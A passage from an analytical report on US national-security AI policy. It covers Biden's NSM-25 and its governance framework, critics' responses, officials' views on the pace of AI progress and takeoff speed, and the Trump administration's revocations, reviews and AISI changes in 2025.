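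Biden also told the White House chief of staff to coordinate faster permits for data centers and for the clean power plants, transmission lines and fiber-optic cables that serve them. Janet Egan of CNAS said that delays in getting permits and power at home had already encouraged companies to invest in data centers abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so developers might train more of their advanced models outside the United States. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) reports a similar warning from Lael Brainard, Biden's national economic adviser, that earlier technologies had moved overseas for lack of public support.

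Biden declared it a national security priority to help highly skilled foreigners in AI enter and work in the United States. The State, Defense and Homeland Security Departments had to use "all available legal authorities" to attract them. Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS called this a bold statement in an election season. She expected opposition from both parties, because the memorandum gave much less space to training American workers.

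Biden also set out to protect US companies from spies. The intelligence agencies had to review their priorities to better detect foreign threats to the AI industry and its chip suppliers. The White House fact sheet said this made such threats "a top-tier intelligence priority". Biden also asked the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would reveal how to train powerful models. The concern was that a rival could avoid most of the cost of developing a model by stealing its weights.

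Finally, Biden wanted the military and intelligence agencies to use more AI, so he told them to revise their hiring rules, make it easier for new companies to win contracts, and share models where possible. *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (Castro, 2024) concluded that the administration took the threat of losing the AI race seriously.

The deadlines roughly show the balance between safety and the memorandum's other aims. The public text contains 30 tasks with a deadline counted from the signing. Thirteen are in section 3.3, on safety and security risks, and the other 17 cover matters such as talent, intelligence, procurement, alliances and rules for the government's own use of AI. When Trump's officials put competition with China first in 2025, they therefore gave more weight to an aim Biden already had.

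This mixture also makes it harder to tell from the memorandum whether officials expected a fast or slow takeoff, since they could want both tests and a larger lead over rivals in either case.

### Rules for the government's own use of AI

On the same day, the White House published a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It governs AI in national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command. It applies to all kinds of AI, whereas the memorandum applies mainly to frontier models. CSIS noted that one reason for keeping the documents separate was to make the framework easier to amend. A committee of senior officials could update it without a new presidential memorandum.

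The framework bans nine kinds of AI use. Agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone. They may not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They also may not remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Some bans have exceptions. For example, an agency may use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it has rigorously tested the system and assigns trained staff to oversee the estimates.

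A second list covers "high-impact" uses, which agencies may pursue with extra precautions. It includes identifying people in real time from biometric data and labeling someone a suspected terrorist. It also includes malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, if the software might spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure. The framework defers to existing Defense Department policy on autonomous weapons.

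Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to write down the system's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, and check the quality of its data. It had to test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. It also had to train operators, guard against them trusting the system too much, and monitor it after deployment. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use the system. Agencies had 180 days to start following these rules.

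An agency's chief AI officer could also waive some precautions for up to a year, and then renew the waiver, if following them would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", according to the copy of the framework in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. The framework required departments to publish the total number of waivers each year, but not the reasons for them.

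Officials presented these limits as a way to speed up adoption. One said on the White House press call that agencies experiment less when they don't know what the law and policy allow. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan made the same argument in a speech the next day. CSIS found the argument plausible, because staff in large bureaucracies often avoid new tools for fear of breaking a rule they don't know about.

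### Too weak or too slow?

Critics who cared most about safety wanted firmer rules. In *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called the memorandum a critical step but warned against "a purely competitive approach". He urged the government to work with its rivals as well as its allies, and wanted compulsory safety requirements to replace voluntary commitments. Parrish and colleagues report that the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the public would not learn enough about which AI tools agencies were using, and that national security agencies were "left to police themselves".

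Others doubted that AISI could do what Biden had asked. In *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of reactions from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, Colin Shea-Blymyer counted eight tasks that AISI had to complete or help with within a year. He wrote that the institute lacked significant funding and staff, and that the division of work between it and agencies such as the NSA was unclear. Biden could not solve the funding problem in the memorandum, which made every task subject to funding from Congress.

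A reporter had already raised the question of compulsion on the press call the evening before the release, asking whether the administration wanted to make companies' safety commitments more "ironclad". An official replied that talks with Congress about regulation were continuing, and that the memorandum was mainly about the commitments the government could make for itself. This fairly described a president's limited powers, but it did not answer Chaudhry's objection. Another reporter raised the danger of using commercial AI tools that produce false information. Officials pointed to pilot projects, classified testing and the existing process for approving national security systems, and promised to keep updating the framework.

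A second group of critics worried that the government was adopting AI too slowly. Scharre argued in the CNAS comments that if the best US labs were 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors, but the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI, then the US lead "doesn't amount to much". Emelia Probasco of CSET wrote that the process for licensing generative AI for the military was still too slow. The administration's point about clear rules addresses only part of this complaint, because clear rules can reassure staff who want to use a tool but don't help if the Pentagon takes years to buy it. Biden gave a working group 210 days to recommend ways to address the slow purchasing.

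Sam Bresnick, also of CSET, came closer to questioning the focus on frontier AI. He noted that the memorandum did not specify any military uses for the most advanced models, and that their value for military decisions and logistics was largely unproven. The memorandum also did not mention smaller models that could run on drones.

Industry and free-market groups responded more favorably to the memorandum. ITI, a trade association for technology companies, praised the prominent role it gave AISI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw it as a balanced approach that sought to avoid overregulation and bureaucratic delay. In late 2024, support for AISI was still compatible with concern about competitiveness.

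### What happened to the deadlines

Only two of the 30 deadlines fell before Biden left office. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to set up a working group on buying AI by November 23, 2024. Chief AI officers from 11 agencies had to form a coordination group by December 8. The framework also gave agencies without a chief AI officer until December 23 to appoint one.

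The next three deadlines in the memorandum, on visas, intelligence priorities and hiring, fell on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration. Every dated task in section 3.3 was due after that. The day after the signing, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS had pointed out that any deadline past January 20 would depend on the next administration "choosing to take up the baton".

CSIS expected a Harris administration to continue most of Biden's AI policy. The Republican platform promised to repeal EO 14110, but CSIS thought Trump might cancel only parts of the memorandum, because he agreed with some of it. In September 2024 he had said he wanted to double the country's electric capacity quickly to compete with China on AI.

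AISI had made an early start on its own tasks with its test of o1 and the TRAINS Taskforce. Its test of Claude came before Biden signed the memorandum, so on a strict count it had published only one of the two tests by the time he left office. But AISI only had to "pursue" two tests, subject to the companies' cooperation, so it could comply even if a company refused.

It is unclear how many of the 28 later tasks agencies completed. Many of the results would have gone to the president or the national security adviser, and some would have been classified, so outsiders might not have seen them even if every agency had delivered on time. Agencies also had a reason to wait, because three days after taking office Trump ordered a review of everything done under EO 14110. Biden had written the memorandum to carry out part of EO 14110.

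The last of the 30 deadlines, for guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research, fell on April 17, 2026. Trump rescinded the memorandum seven weeks later. By then the first deadline for every task had passed, so he formally ended only the recurring work, such as AISI's yearly report to the president, and any tasks agencies had left unfinished.

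## What Biden officials believed about the speed of AI progress

In section 1(e) of NSM-25, Biden wrote only that AI may keep getting more powerful. His advisers said more, but much of it came after they had left office, when they risked nothing by claiming to have foreseen AGI. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser for AI, both spoke at length about the speed of AI progress.

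### Sullivan's range of forecasts

Sullivan presented the memorandum at the National Defense University in Washington on the day of its release. He said that AI was advancing faster than other technologies had (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). His example was protein folding. By 2018, scientists had found the structures of about 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of work. By 2022, Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for almost every known protein, hundreds of millions in all. Sullivan also said that an AI application the government was working on could look "fundamentally different six weeks from now".

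Sullivan asked lab chiefs, researchers and others what would come next, and got widely different answers. Some experts expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves", and thought this could happen "well within this decade". Others thought progress had stalled or soon would, and that applying existing AI would matter most. Sullivan called this degree of uncertainty unprecedented. He made no forecast, and said his job was to prepare the government for "every scenario along the spectrum".

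The phrase "building on themselves" comes close to describing recursive self-improvement, but Sullivan attributed the idea to some experts and did not endorse it. The phrase is also ambiguous. Exponential growth strictly means a constant growth rate, whereas an intelligence explosion requires the rate to rise.

An official who took both ends of this range seriously would favor measures that help in either case, such as testing new models, protecting chip supplies and getting agencies to use the AI they already had. NSM-25 contained all of these, but it had to satisfy many agencies and might have contained the same mixture whatever Sullivan believed.

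Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* quotes a press account of a planning exercise he organized in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might unfold. The possibilities ranged from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". He was treating AGI as a contingency two years before Biden signed the memorandum, which never used the term.

### Warnings and orders in the last week

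Sullivan sounded more urgent in January 2025. At a White House briefing on January 13, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat facing the next administration. Rather than China or Russia, he named the "breathtaking speed" with which AI would transform the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). Days later, he warned in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or the United States prevailed.

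This is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about the pace of AI progress. He had already called it "breathtaking" in October, and a departing official who wants his successors to listen has reason to sound urgent. The dangers he listed to Axios were the spread of lethal weapons, job losses and widespread misinformation, all of which could happen without a fast takeoff. He also said he was not "an AI doomer".

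Biden's officials took two larger steps that same week. On January 13, the Commerce Department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a policy on how AI should spread around the world that Sullivan had previewed in October. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule created a worldwide licensing requirement for exports of advanced AI chips. The rule also put new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private).

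The control on model weights is better evidence of what officials expected from AI than the control on chips. Advanced chips have many uses, so a government might restrict them without expecting much from any particular model. Restricting the export of a trained model makes sense only if officials think that some models are, or soon will be, too valuable or dangerous to let rivals have. But the control doesn't show whether they expected a slow takeoff, in which stolen weights would save a rival the cost of training, or a fast one, in which the weights might also give it an automated AI researcher.

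The AI diffusion rule's worldwide licensing requirement burdens chipmakers and friendly governments, so it would normally be strong evidence that Biden officials believed AI was advancing quickly. That evidence is weaker because the rule was issued as Biden was leaving office. Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to comply with some of it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*. Most of the burden would therefore fall on the Trump administration, which decided not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

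On January 14, Biden signed an order on AI data centers. Its main instruction was for agencies to find federal land suitable for data centers and clean power projects and lease it to developers, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). In the White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), Biden argued that building AI at home would help keep "powerful future systems" away from adversaries. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), he also said that the effort would help the country lead the world in clean energy, and that small businesses and startups would get some of the new capacity.

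Large data centers and power plants take years to build, so the order suggests that Biden's officials expected developers to need far more computing power later in the decade and did not think AI had reached a plateau. It is not evidence that they expected a fast takeoff, because someone who thought a takeoff would begin and end within two years would probably care more about the chips already installed. Trump revoked the order in July 2025 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

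### Buchanan's forecast

Buchanan was more definite than Sullivan, but he spoke six weeks after leaving office. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a podcast interview that the *New York Times* published on March 4, 2025, he told the columnist Ezra Klein that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming". He said it would not arrive during their time in office, so the next team would have to deal with it.

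Buchanan used AGI in its usual sense, and Klein described the forecast as two to three years. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports, more loosely, that Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade. He based this on trends, saying that one could "draw the lines on the graph" and see that it was coming fairly soon. In NSM-25, Biden had also reasoned from trends but gave no date. In both cases, the trends are more relevant to when AGI might arrive than to how fast takeoff would be.

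Buchanan seems to have considered losing America's lead the greatest risk. He expected AGI to bring "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities", and said that staying ahead was fundamental to US national security. He also warned that unchecked use of AI could seriously encroach on people's rights, and worried about lax security around AI at San Francisco house parties.

People outside the Democratic Party also took seriously the idea that AGI could arrive soon. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose members are chosen by both parties' leaders in Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop AGI.

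### Were the policies too small for the belief?

Klein told Buchanan that the policies seemed modest compared with the forecast. He asked why everything was voluntary, and why the government had requested only safety data, if perhaps the most transformative technology in human history was two or three years away. He said that, apart from chip controls, nobody seemed able to explain what should be done.

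Klein was summarizing what he had heard Buchanan say, and he slightly understated what Biden had done. Companies had to report under EO 14110, but they only had to provide information, so Klein's main point is still correct.

Buchanan replied that policymakers should understand a measure before they adopt it. He thought it "entirely intellectually consistent" to expect AGI soon without a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He considered chip controls unusual because they were "robustly good" and would provide more time. The administration, he said, had also tried to build institutions such as AISI, which would help its successors decide how much to regulate.

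The charge of inconsistency fails because an official can be nearly certain that a technology is coming and still not know which rules would make it safer. In the earlier formula, a high p does not determine b, the harm that oversight would avert.

Whether waiting was wise depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose a new rule takes two years to write and bring into force, and officials start work on the day AGI arrives. If takeoff lasts five years, the rule will be in force for the last three. If takeoff lasts six months, the rule will take effect eighteen months after takeoff ends. Buchanan's willingness to wait therefore makes sense for someone who expects a slow takeoff, even if they expect AGI soon. Someone who thought a fast takeoff likely would need at least some rules ready in advance.

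One commenter in an online forum's discussion of *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* was much harsher, arguing that anyone who appreciated the danger would want to nationalize or ban the technology. The commenter doubted the companies' timelines but thought that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 justified decisive action. That is a reasonable argument for doing something, but it doesn't show that either measure would reduce the danger, since a government that took over the labs might, for example, develop AI faster.

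Buchanan's reply is least convincing on preparation. Biden's officials could have used the compulsory reports to ask companies how much of their AI research was being done by AI. They did not need a theory of regulation to ask this, and the answers would have helped their successors decide when to act.

AISI was also vulnerable because it rested on the president's authority alone. If officials expected AGI to arrive under a later president, they had good reason to want an institute that president could not easily dismantle. Only Congress could provide that, and Sullivan later said Congress usually reacts to complex issues only after real-world effects, such as an attack or widespread job losses. Congress's slowness partly excuses AISI's weak legal basis, but it doesn't explain why officials failed to ask about automated research.

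*The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that under both Biden and Trump the government acted as "chief enabler" of American companies in a race to AGI. Private comments to Axios from Biden's senior advisers support this. The advisers had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but said that every move was calculated to keep China from winning. On this account, the administration did act on its belief about the speed of AI progress, mainly by trying to preserve the American lead.

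Some in the industry saw the same officials as a threat. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who was helping with Trump's transition, called his discussions with them "absolutely horrifying" and feared that the officials might strangle AI startups. Sullivan remembered a friendlier conversation, in which Andreessen urged him to consider the benefits of the world using American AI as well as the risks, and Sullivan thought this was a fair point.

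### Marcus's objection to the forecast

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, thought that the forecast itself was wrong. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero. He argued that AI still lacked four abilities:

- applying abstract ideas to cases unlike those in its training data
- reasoning reliably with abstractions
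- keeping track of individuals and their properties without inventing facts
- reliably understanding complex sentence structure and meaning

Marcus had published the same list of four problems in 2001 and saw no principled solution to any of them. One of his examples was OpenAI's o1-mini, which failed at multiplying very long numbers, a task a good calculator can do perfectly. He thought it implausible that problems that had lasted a quarter of a century would all be solved within three years. He also cited the mixed reviews of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. He argued that companies with high valuations to justify had persuaded many nontechnical officials that AGI was closer than it was.

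The warning about companies' motives is sensible, since Sullivan had relied partly on conversations with lab chiefs, although he later said he had consulted skeptics too. The argument from history is weaker, because past failure to solve a problem is a less reliable guide to its future when spending on it is rising steeply. A system might also do most cognitive work well without a principled solution to any of the four problems. Later evidence, such as Anthropic's 2026 figures on the share of its own research that AI was doing, makes "almost zero" look overconfident.

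Marcus also objected that chip controls and investment in data centers rested "almost entirely" on the assumption that AGI was near and that language models would lead to it. This is truer of data centers than of chip controls, because a government might restrict chip exports over what AI can already do for armies and intelligence agencies. Marcus had a stronger point when he complained that Klein and Buchanan had hardly discussed what to do if the forecast failed, such as paying for research into other approaches. Sullivan had at least criticized a significant fall in federal spending on non-defense research in his October speech.

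In his article, Marcus praised Buchanan for admitting uncertainty. Klein then wrote to Marcus suggesting that Buchanan had been unsure what to do about AGI rather than when it would come, and Marcus conceded that Klein might well be right. If so, Buchanan believed in early AGI more firmly than his talk of humility implied. Marcus also guessed that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought AGI was imminent, though Sacks later rejected the idea of a rapid takeoff.

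### Early AGI or fast takeoff?

Buchanan expected early AGI, and Sullivan considered it a serious possibility. Neither seems to have expected a fast takeoff, although Sullivan did not rule it out.

Sullivan gave his fullest account in August 2025, seven months after leaving office, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said governments should plan for the "distinct possibility" of transformative AI within a couple of years, and that he had taken this possibility seriously in office. But he would not call it inevitable or say it was certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. This matches his 2024 speech, so hindsight probably did not distort his account much.

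He was less comfortable with takeoff, saying that he found recursive self-improvement hard to grasp and preferred to think in linear, concrete terms about security, the economy and society. Even so, he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies set off an intelligence explosion within a few years, and had shared it widely. Some of the technologists he consulted found it entirely credible, and others were more doubtful. He argued that dealing with nearer problems, such as AI-assisted hacking, would prepare the government for the extreme case. That is plausible only if the government has enough time to learn from the nearer problems before the extreme case arrives.

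The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked whether a huge data center in Saudi Arabia might host a self-improvement loop beyond US control. Sullivan strongly agreed that frontier training should stay in the United States. But the reason he had just given, that the country should not depend on the Middle East for computing power as it once had for oil, would apply even if AI progressed slowly.

In January 2026, Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who had built AI systems for the government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Kritik Bakış republished. They ask whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or plateau, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and the essay presents a way to plan for several of them at once.

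Two of these worlds differ only in how far AI progresses. In both, breakthroughs are hard to copy, China is racing, and the US government has the same aims, so the differences in policy come from beliefs about how far AI will progress. If superintelligence is achievable, the United States might need a "Manhattan Project 2.0", with export controls as tight as it can enforce, and loss of human control becomes a central concern. If AI plateaus, Sullivan and Feldman recommend steady research spending, long-term industrial policy and rapid adoption, and worry more about misuse.

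Biden's policy looked more like one for the second world. He wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, focused testing mainly on misuse and proposed no emergency mobilization. The January rule on chips and weights was closer to a policy for the first world, although Sullivan and Feldman would keep some export controls and protect models in both. This suggests that his officials were hedging against superintelligence but did not think it was the most likely outcome.

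The essay is less helpful on takeoff speed. It defines superintelligence partly by its capacity for recursive self-improvement, and the alternative it offers is a plateau. Slow, steady progress to AGI and beyond does not clearly fit either outcome, though the essay acknowledges that each question could have intermediate answers. It treats the possibility that self-improvement might make an early lead permanent as an extreme case, not as its starting assumption.

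Buchanan's later writing also points to obstacles that would slow AI down. He wrote *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) with Tantum Collins, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council. They argued that the government's light-touch approach was reaching its limits because further progress depended on electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies. They cited Anthropic's estimate that AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power in the United States by 2028, and warned that the build-out would stall without more electricity. They expected officials to face decisions on "exceptionally tight timelines", for example if a single user could cause a catastrophe. But most of their proposals, such as new power plants and better immigration policy, would take years to have an effect. Buchanan disclosed that he advised Anthropic, which stood to benefit from government help with power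 and security.

In May 2026, Sullivan (2026) wrote in *The Tech High Ground* that the technology contest with China had no end date and that the work ahead would take "decades, not years". He was also writing about batteries and biotechnology, where progress may well be slower. But he included AI in the same contest and warned against treating the contest as a race to a finish line, which suggests he did not expect a fast takeoff to settle it within a few years.

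## January to May 2025: the new administration revokes and reviews

Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda listed in *Executive Order 14148* (2025).

Trump's stated reasons for the whole list of revocations concerned diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation. He mentioned artificial intelligence only when giving the title of one of the orders he was revoking.

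### The AI order of January 23

Three days later Trump signed an order solely about AI, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He wrote that some existing policies were barriers to innovation, and that AI systems had to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not specify which of Biden's requirements had hindered innovation.

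The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), is blunter. It accuses Biden of imposing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" and needless government control over AI development, and presents the new order as fulfilling a promise. It also credits the new order with revoking EO 14110, which Trump had already revoked on January 20.

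Neither the two orders nor the fact sheet contains a forecast of AI progress. Trump gave no date for AGI, did not say how quickly models were improving, and did not discuss the dangers Biden had listed in EO 14110. The fact sheet does urge the country to "act decisively" to keep its lead over rivals. It traces this aim to an order on AI leadership that Trump signed in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so he did not need a new forecast in 2025 to want American dominance in AI.

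DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on the day of the inauguration. A week later, as US technology shares fell sharply, Trump said the release was a wake-up call for American industry. He had already signed both orders, so R1 explains the talk of a race in February, when The Daily Signal (2025) described DeepSeek as dominating the headlines, better than it explains the orders.

### What came under review

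In EO 14179, Trump told his assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser to review everything that agencies had done under EO 14110. They had to identify any action that conflicted with the goal of AI dominance or might be an obstacle to it. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. If that took time, agencies had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

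*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order as telling officials to terminate all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models. The order's text is narrower, because a measure could stay if it posed no obstacle to U.S. dominance. Trump did not ask the reviewers whether a measure reduced any danger, so a safety test could survive if it cost companies little or if someone argued that it helped the United States compete.

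Trump also gave his advisers 180 days, until July 22, to write an AI Action Plan. He gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days, until March 24, to revise two Biden memoranda on how agencies buy and use AI.

NSM-25 came under a separate review. In his first-day order, Trump had told the national security adviser to examine every national security memorandum issued under Biden for harm to "national security, domestic resilience, and American values". The adviser had 45 days, until March 6, to recommend which ones to rescind. NSM-25 presumably also fell under the January 23 review, because it was a product of EO 14110.

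Trump rescinded a second batch of Biden's actions that month, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), but he left NSM-25 in force. He had not required the adviser to publish any recommendations. Officials may have decided that NSM-25 was useful because much of it was about competing with China, or they may have had more urgent things to do.

### What lapsed and what survived

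The reporting rules for large AI models lapsed at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports but had not finalized it, so there was no regulation to keep the requirement in force. The government therefore lost its regular notice of large training runs, though Trump could still have used the Defense Production Act to demand similar reports.

Other federal arrangements did not depend on EO 14110. Revoking it did not abolish AISI, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, and AISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also survived. The national emergency over cyberattacks that Barack Obama declared in 2015 remained in effect too, although Biden had used EO 14110 to amend the order declaring it. Trump confirmed this to Congress in a letter of March 17, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

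| Biden measure | Position at the end of May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reporting rules for large models | Ended January 20 |
| NSM-25 | In force |
| AISI | Open, without its first director |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | In force |
| OMB memoranda on agencies' use of AI | Replaced April 3 |
| Export rule on chips and model weights | Withdrawal announced May 13 |
| Order on AI data centers | In force (revoked July 23) |

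The two measures in the table that imposed direct duties on AI developers and chip exporters ended, while the voluntary testing agreements continued. This is more consistent with a dislike of burdens on business than with a judgment that AI was less dangerous than Biden had thought, which would have been a reason to stop the tests too.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the period's fullest explanation of the new policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Safety had been the theme of the first summit in the series, which Britain hosted in November 2023.

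France, the summit's host, had already moved in the same direction. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how President Emmanuel Macron replaced the earlier focus on safety with one on innovation, investment and adoption, and announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments for France. This turn from safety to opportunity did not require a new leader, since Macron had also been president at the time of the British summit.

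Vance mainly argued that AI was a young industry and that excessive regulation could kill it "just as it's taking off". He pointed to the EU's data protection law, which he said imposed endless legal costs on small firms and had led some to block European users. He also objected to the EU's rules on online content, which he thought led to censorship, and promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias. He cited image generators that had depicted George Washington as black as an example of such bias.

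He also argued that countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that not all safety concerns would "go out the window", but that "focus matters". Near the end he compared AI to a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, calling such weapons dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse by bad people but not loss of control, since a sword cannot act without someone holding it.

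Several of his remarks touch on the future course of AI. He said it would "never replace human beings" and that its most immediate uses would almost all supplement people's work. Taken literally, the first remark rules out the full automation of labor. But he also said that the administration would "refuse to view" AI as a technology that would inevitably automate jobs away, which is how a politician describes a commitment, not a prediction. He gave workers similar reassurance in March, as reported in Nextgov's *‘We shouldn’t be afraid of artificial intelligence,’ Vance advises US workers* (2025). (He said more about advanced AI in interviews.)

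Vance also said that AI could not "take off" without the energy infrastructure to support it. He meant the industry's growth, not takeoff in the technical sense, though a shortage of power is one of the usual reasons for expecting takeoff to be slow. He likened AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, which took decades to transform economies, and said that overregulation could prevent this new industrial revolution. Someone who expected AI to improve itself rapidly would probably not describe progress as so easy to stop. These remarks are at most hints that Vance expected gradual progress, because the speech was meant to persuade Europeans to regulate less.

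The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's "full-throated rejection" of Europe's precautionary approach. The policy researcher Miles Brundage was more critical in *Emergency blog post* but found some things to like. He inferred by elimination that Vance might accept light rules aimed only at the most extreme risks. He also welcomed Vance's promise to protect American AI and chips from theft, which he took to include theft of model weights or trade secrets.

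### The declaration the United States refused to sign

The summit ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. According to CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed it, including China. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) noted that neither government immediately explained why.

A British spokesperson later said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. According to CSIS, the US reportedly objected to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These were familiar disputes in American politics, and none of them depends on how fast AI will progress.

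Whether a country signed the declaration also did not show how much it cared about safety. The declaration listed "safe" and "secure" among the qualities AI should have, but CSIS found that safety had almost disappeared from the summit's official documents. The Future of Life Institute, which had wanted stricter rules in NSM-25, urged countries not to sign because it considered the text too vague and unambitious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Brundage thought Vance's single sentence on safety was in some respects stronger than the leaked text of the declaration.

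### Departures and layoffs

AISI had lost its director, Elizabeth Kelly, a week earlier. She announced her departure on LinkedIn, with no public sign of a policy dispute. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported that her departure left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain. Kelly had helped write EO 14110 as an economic adviser to Biden (Whitford, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, 2025). Officials that close to one president seldom stay long under the next, so her exit is weak evidence of what the new administration thought of testing.

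The American delegation went to Paris without AISI's staff, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The same report, published on February 19, said NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that AISI would be "gutted". Fortune concluded the next day that AISI was "effectively done for". NIST had about 3,400 employees, so the reported cuts would have removed roughly one in seven.

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Fortune that the government would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI, and that the savings would be trivial.

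NIST actually dismissed 73 probationary employees on March 3, about 15% of the number in the earlier report. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that carry out the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking, and none were technical staff.

AISI had seemed so exposed because Trump's cost-cutters were targeting probationary employees across the government, who are mostly people recently hired or promoted. AISI was little more than a year old, so a large share of its staff would have been on probation. Officials could have emptied the institute this way without forming any view of its work. The cuts are also poor evidence of the administration's priorities for AI, because they fell most heavily on chipmaking, which Vance had just named as a way to win the AI future.

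### The revised research agreement

A change at AISI's consortium of outside organizations was more deliberate. In March, Will Knight reported in *WIRED* that NIST had sent members a revised version of the standard agreement under which they contribute research. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias, "to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It had also dropped work on labeling AI-generated content and tracing its origin, and asked one group to develop testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI.

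The wording closely follows the policy sentence of EO 14179, which suggests that NIST was adapting its paperwork to the president's order. The old agreement listed "AI safety" alongside fairness and responsible AI, so officials who saw all three as labels for a progressive social agenda could have struck them out together without thinking about weapons or autonomous systems. In April, Whitford wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (2025) that the directive had raised questions about how Republican priorities might shape the way NIST studies and evaluates powerful AI.

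The revised agreement narrowed what outside researchers could expect to work on. For example, the new text had no obvious place for research on detecting deception in models. NIST nevertheless kept the consortium going, and in 2026 it removed "safety" from the name, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports.

### The April memoranda

OMB replaced the two Biden memoranda on April 3, ten days after Trump's deadline. According to Government Technology, the originals had guided agencies on managing the risks of AI, buying it and governing its use. The new memoranda are M-25-21, on agencies' use of AI, and M-25-22, on buying it.

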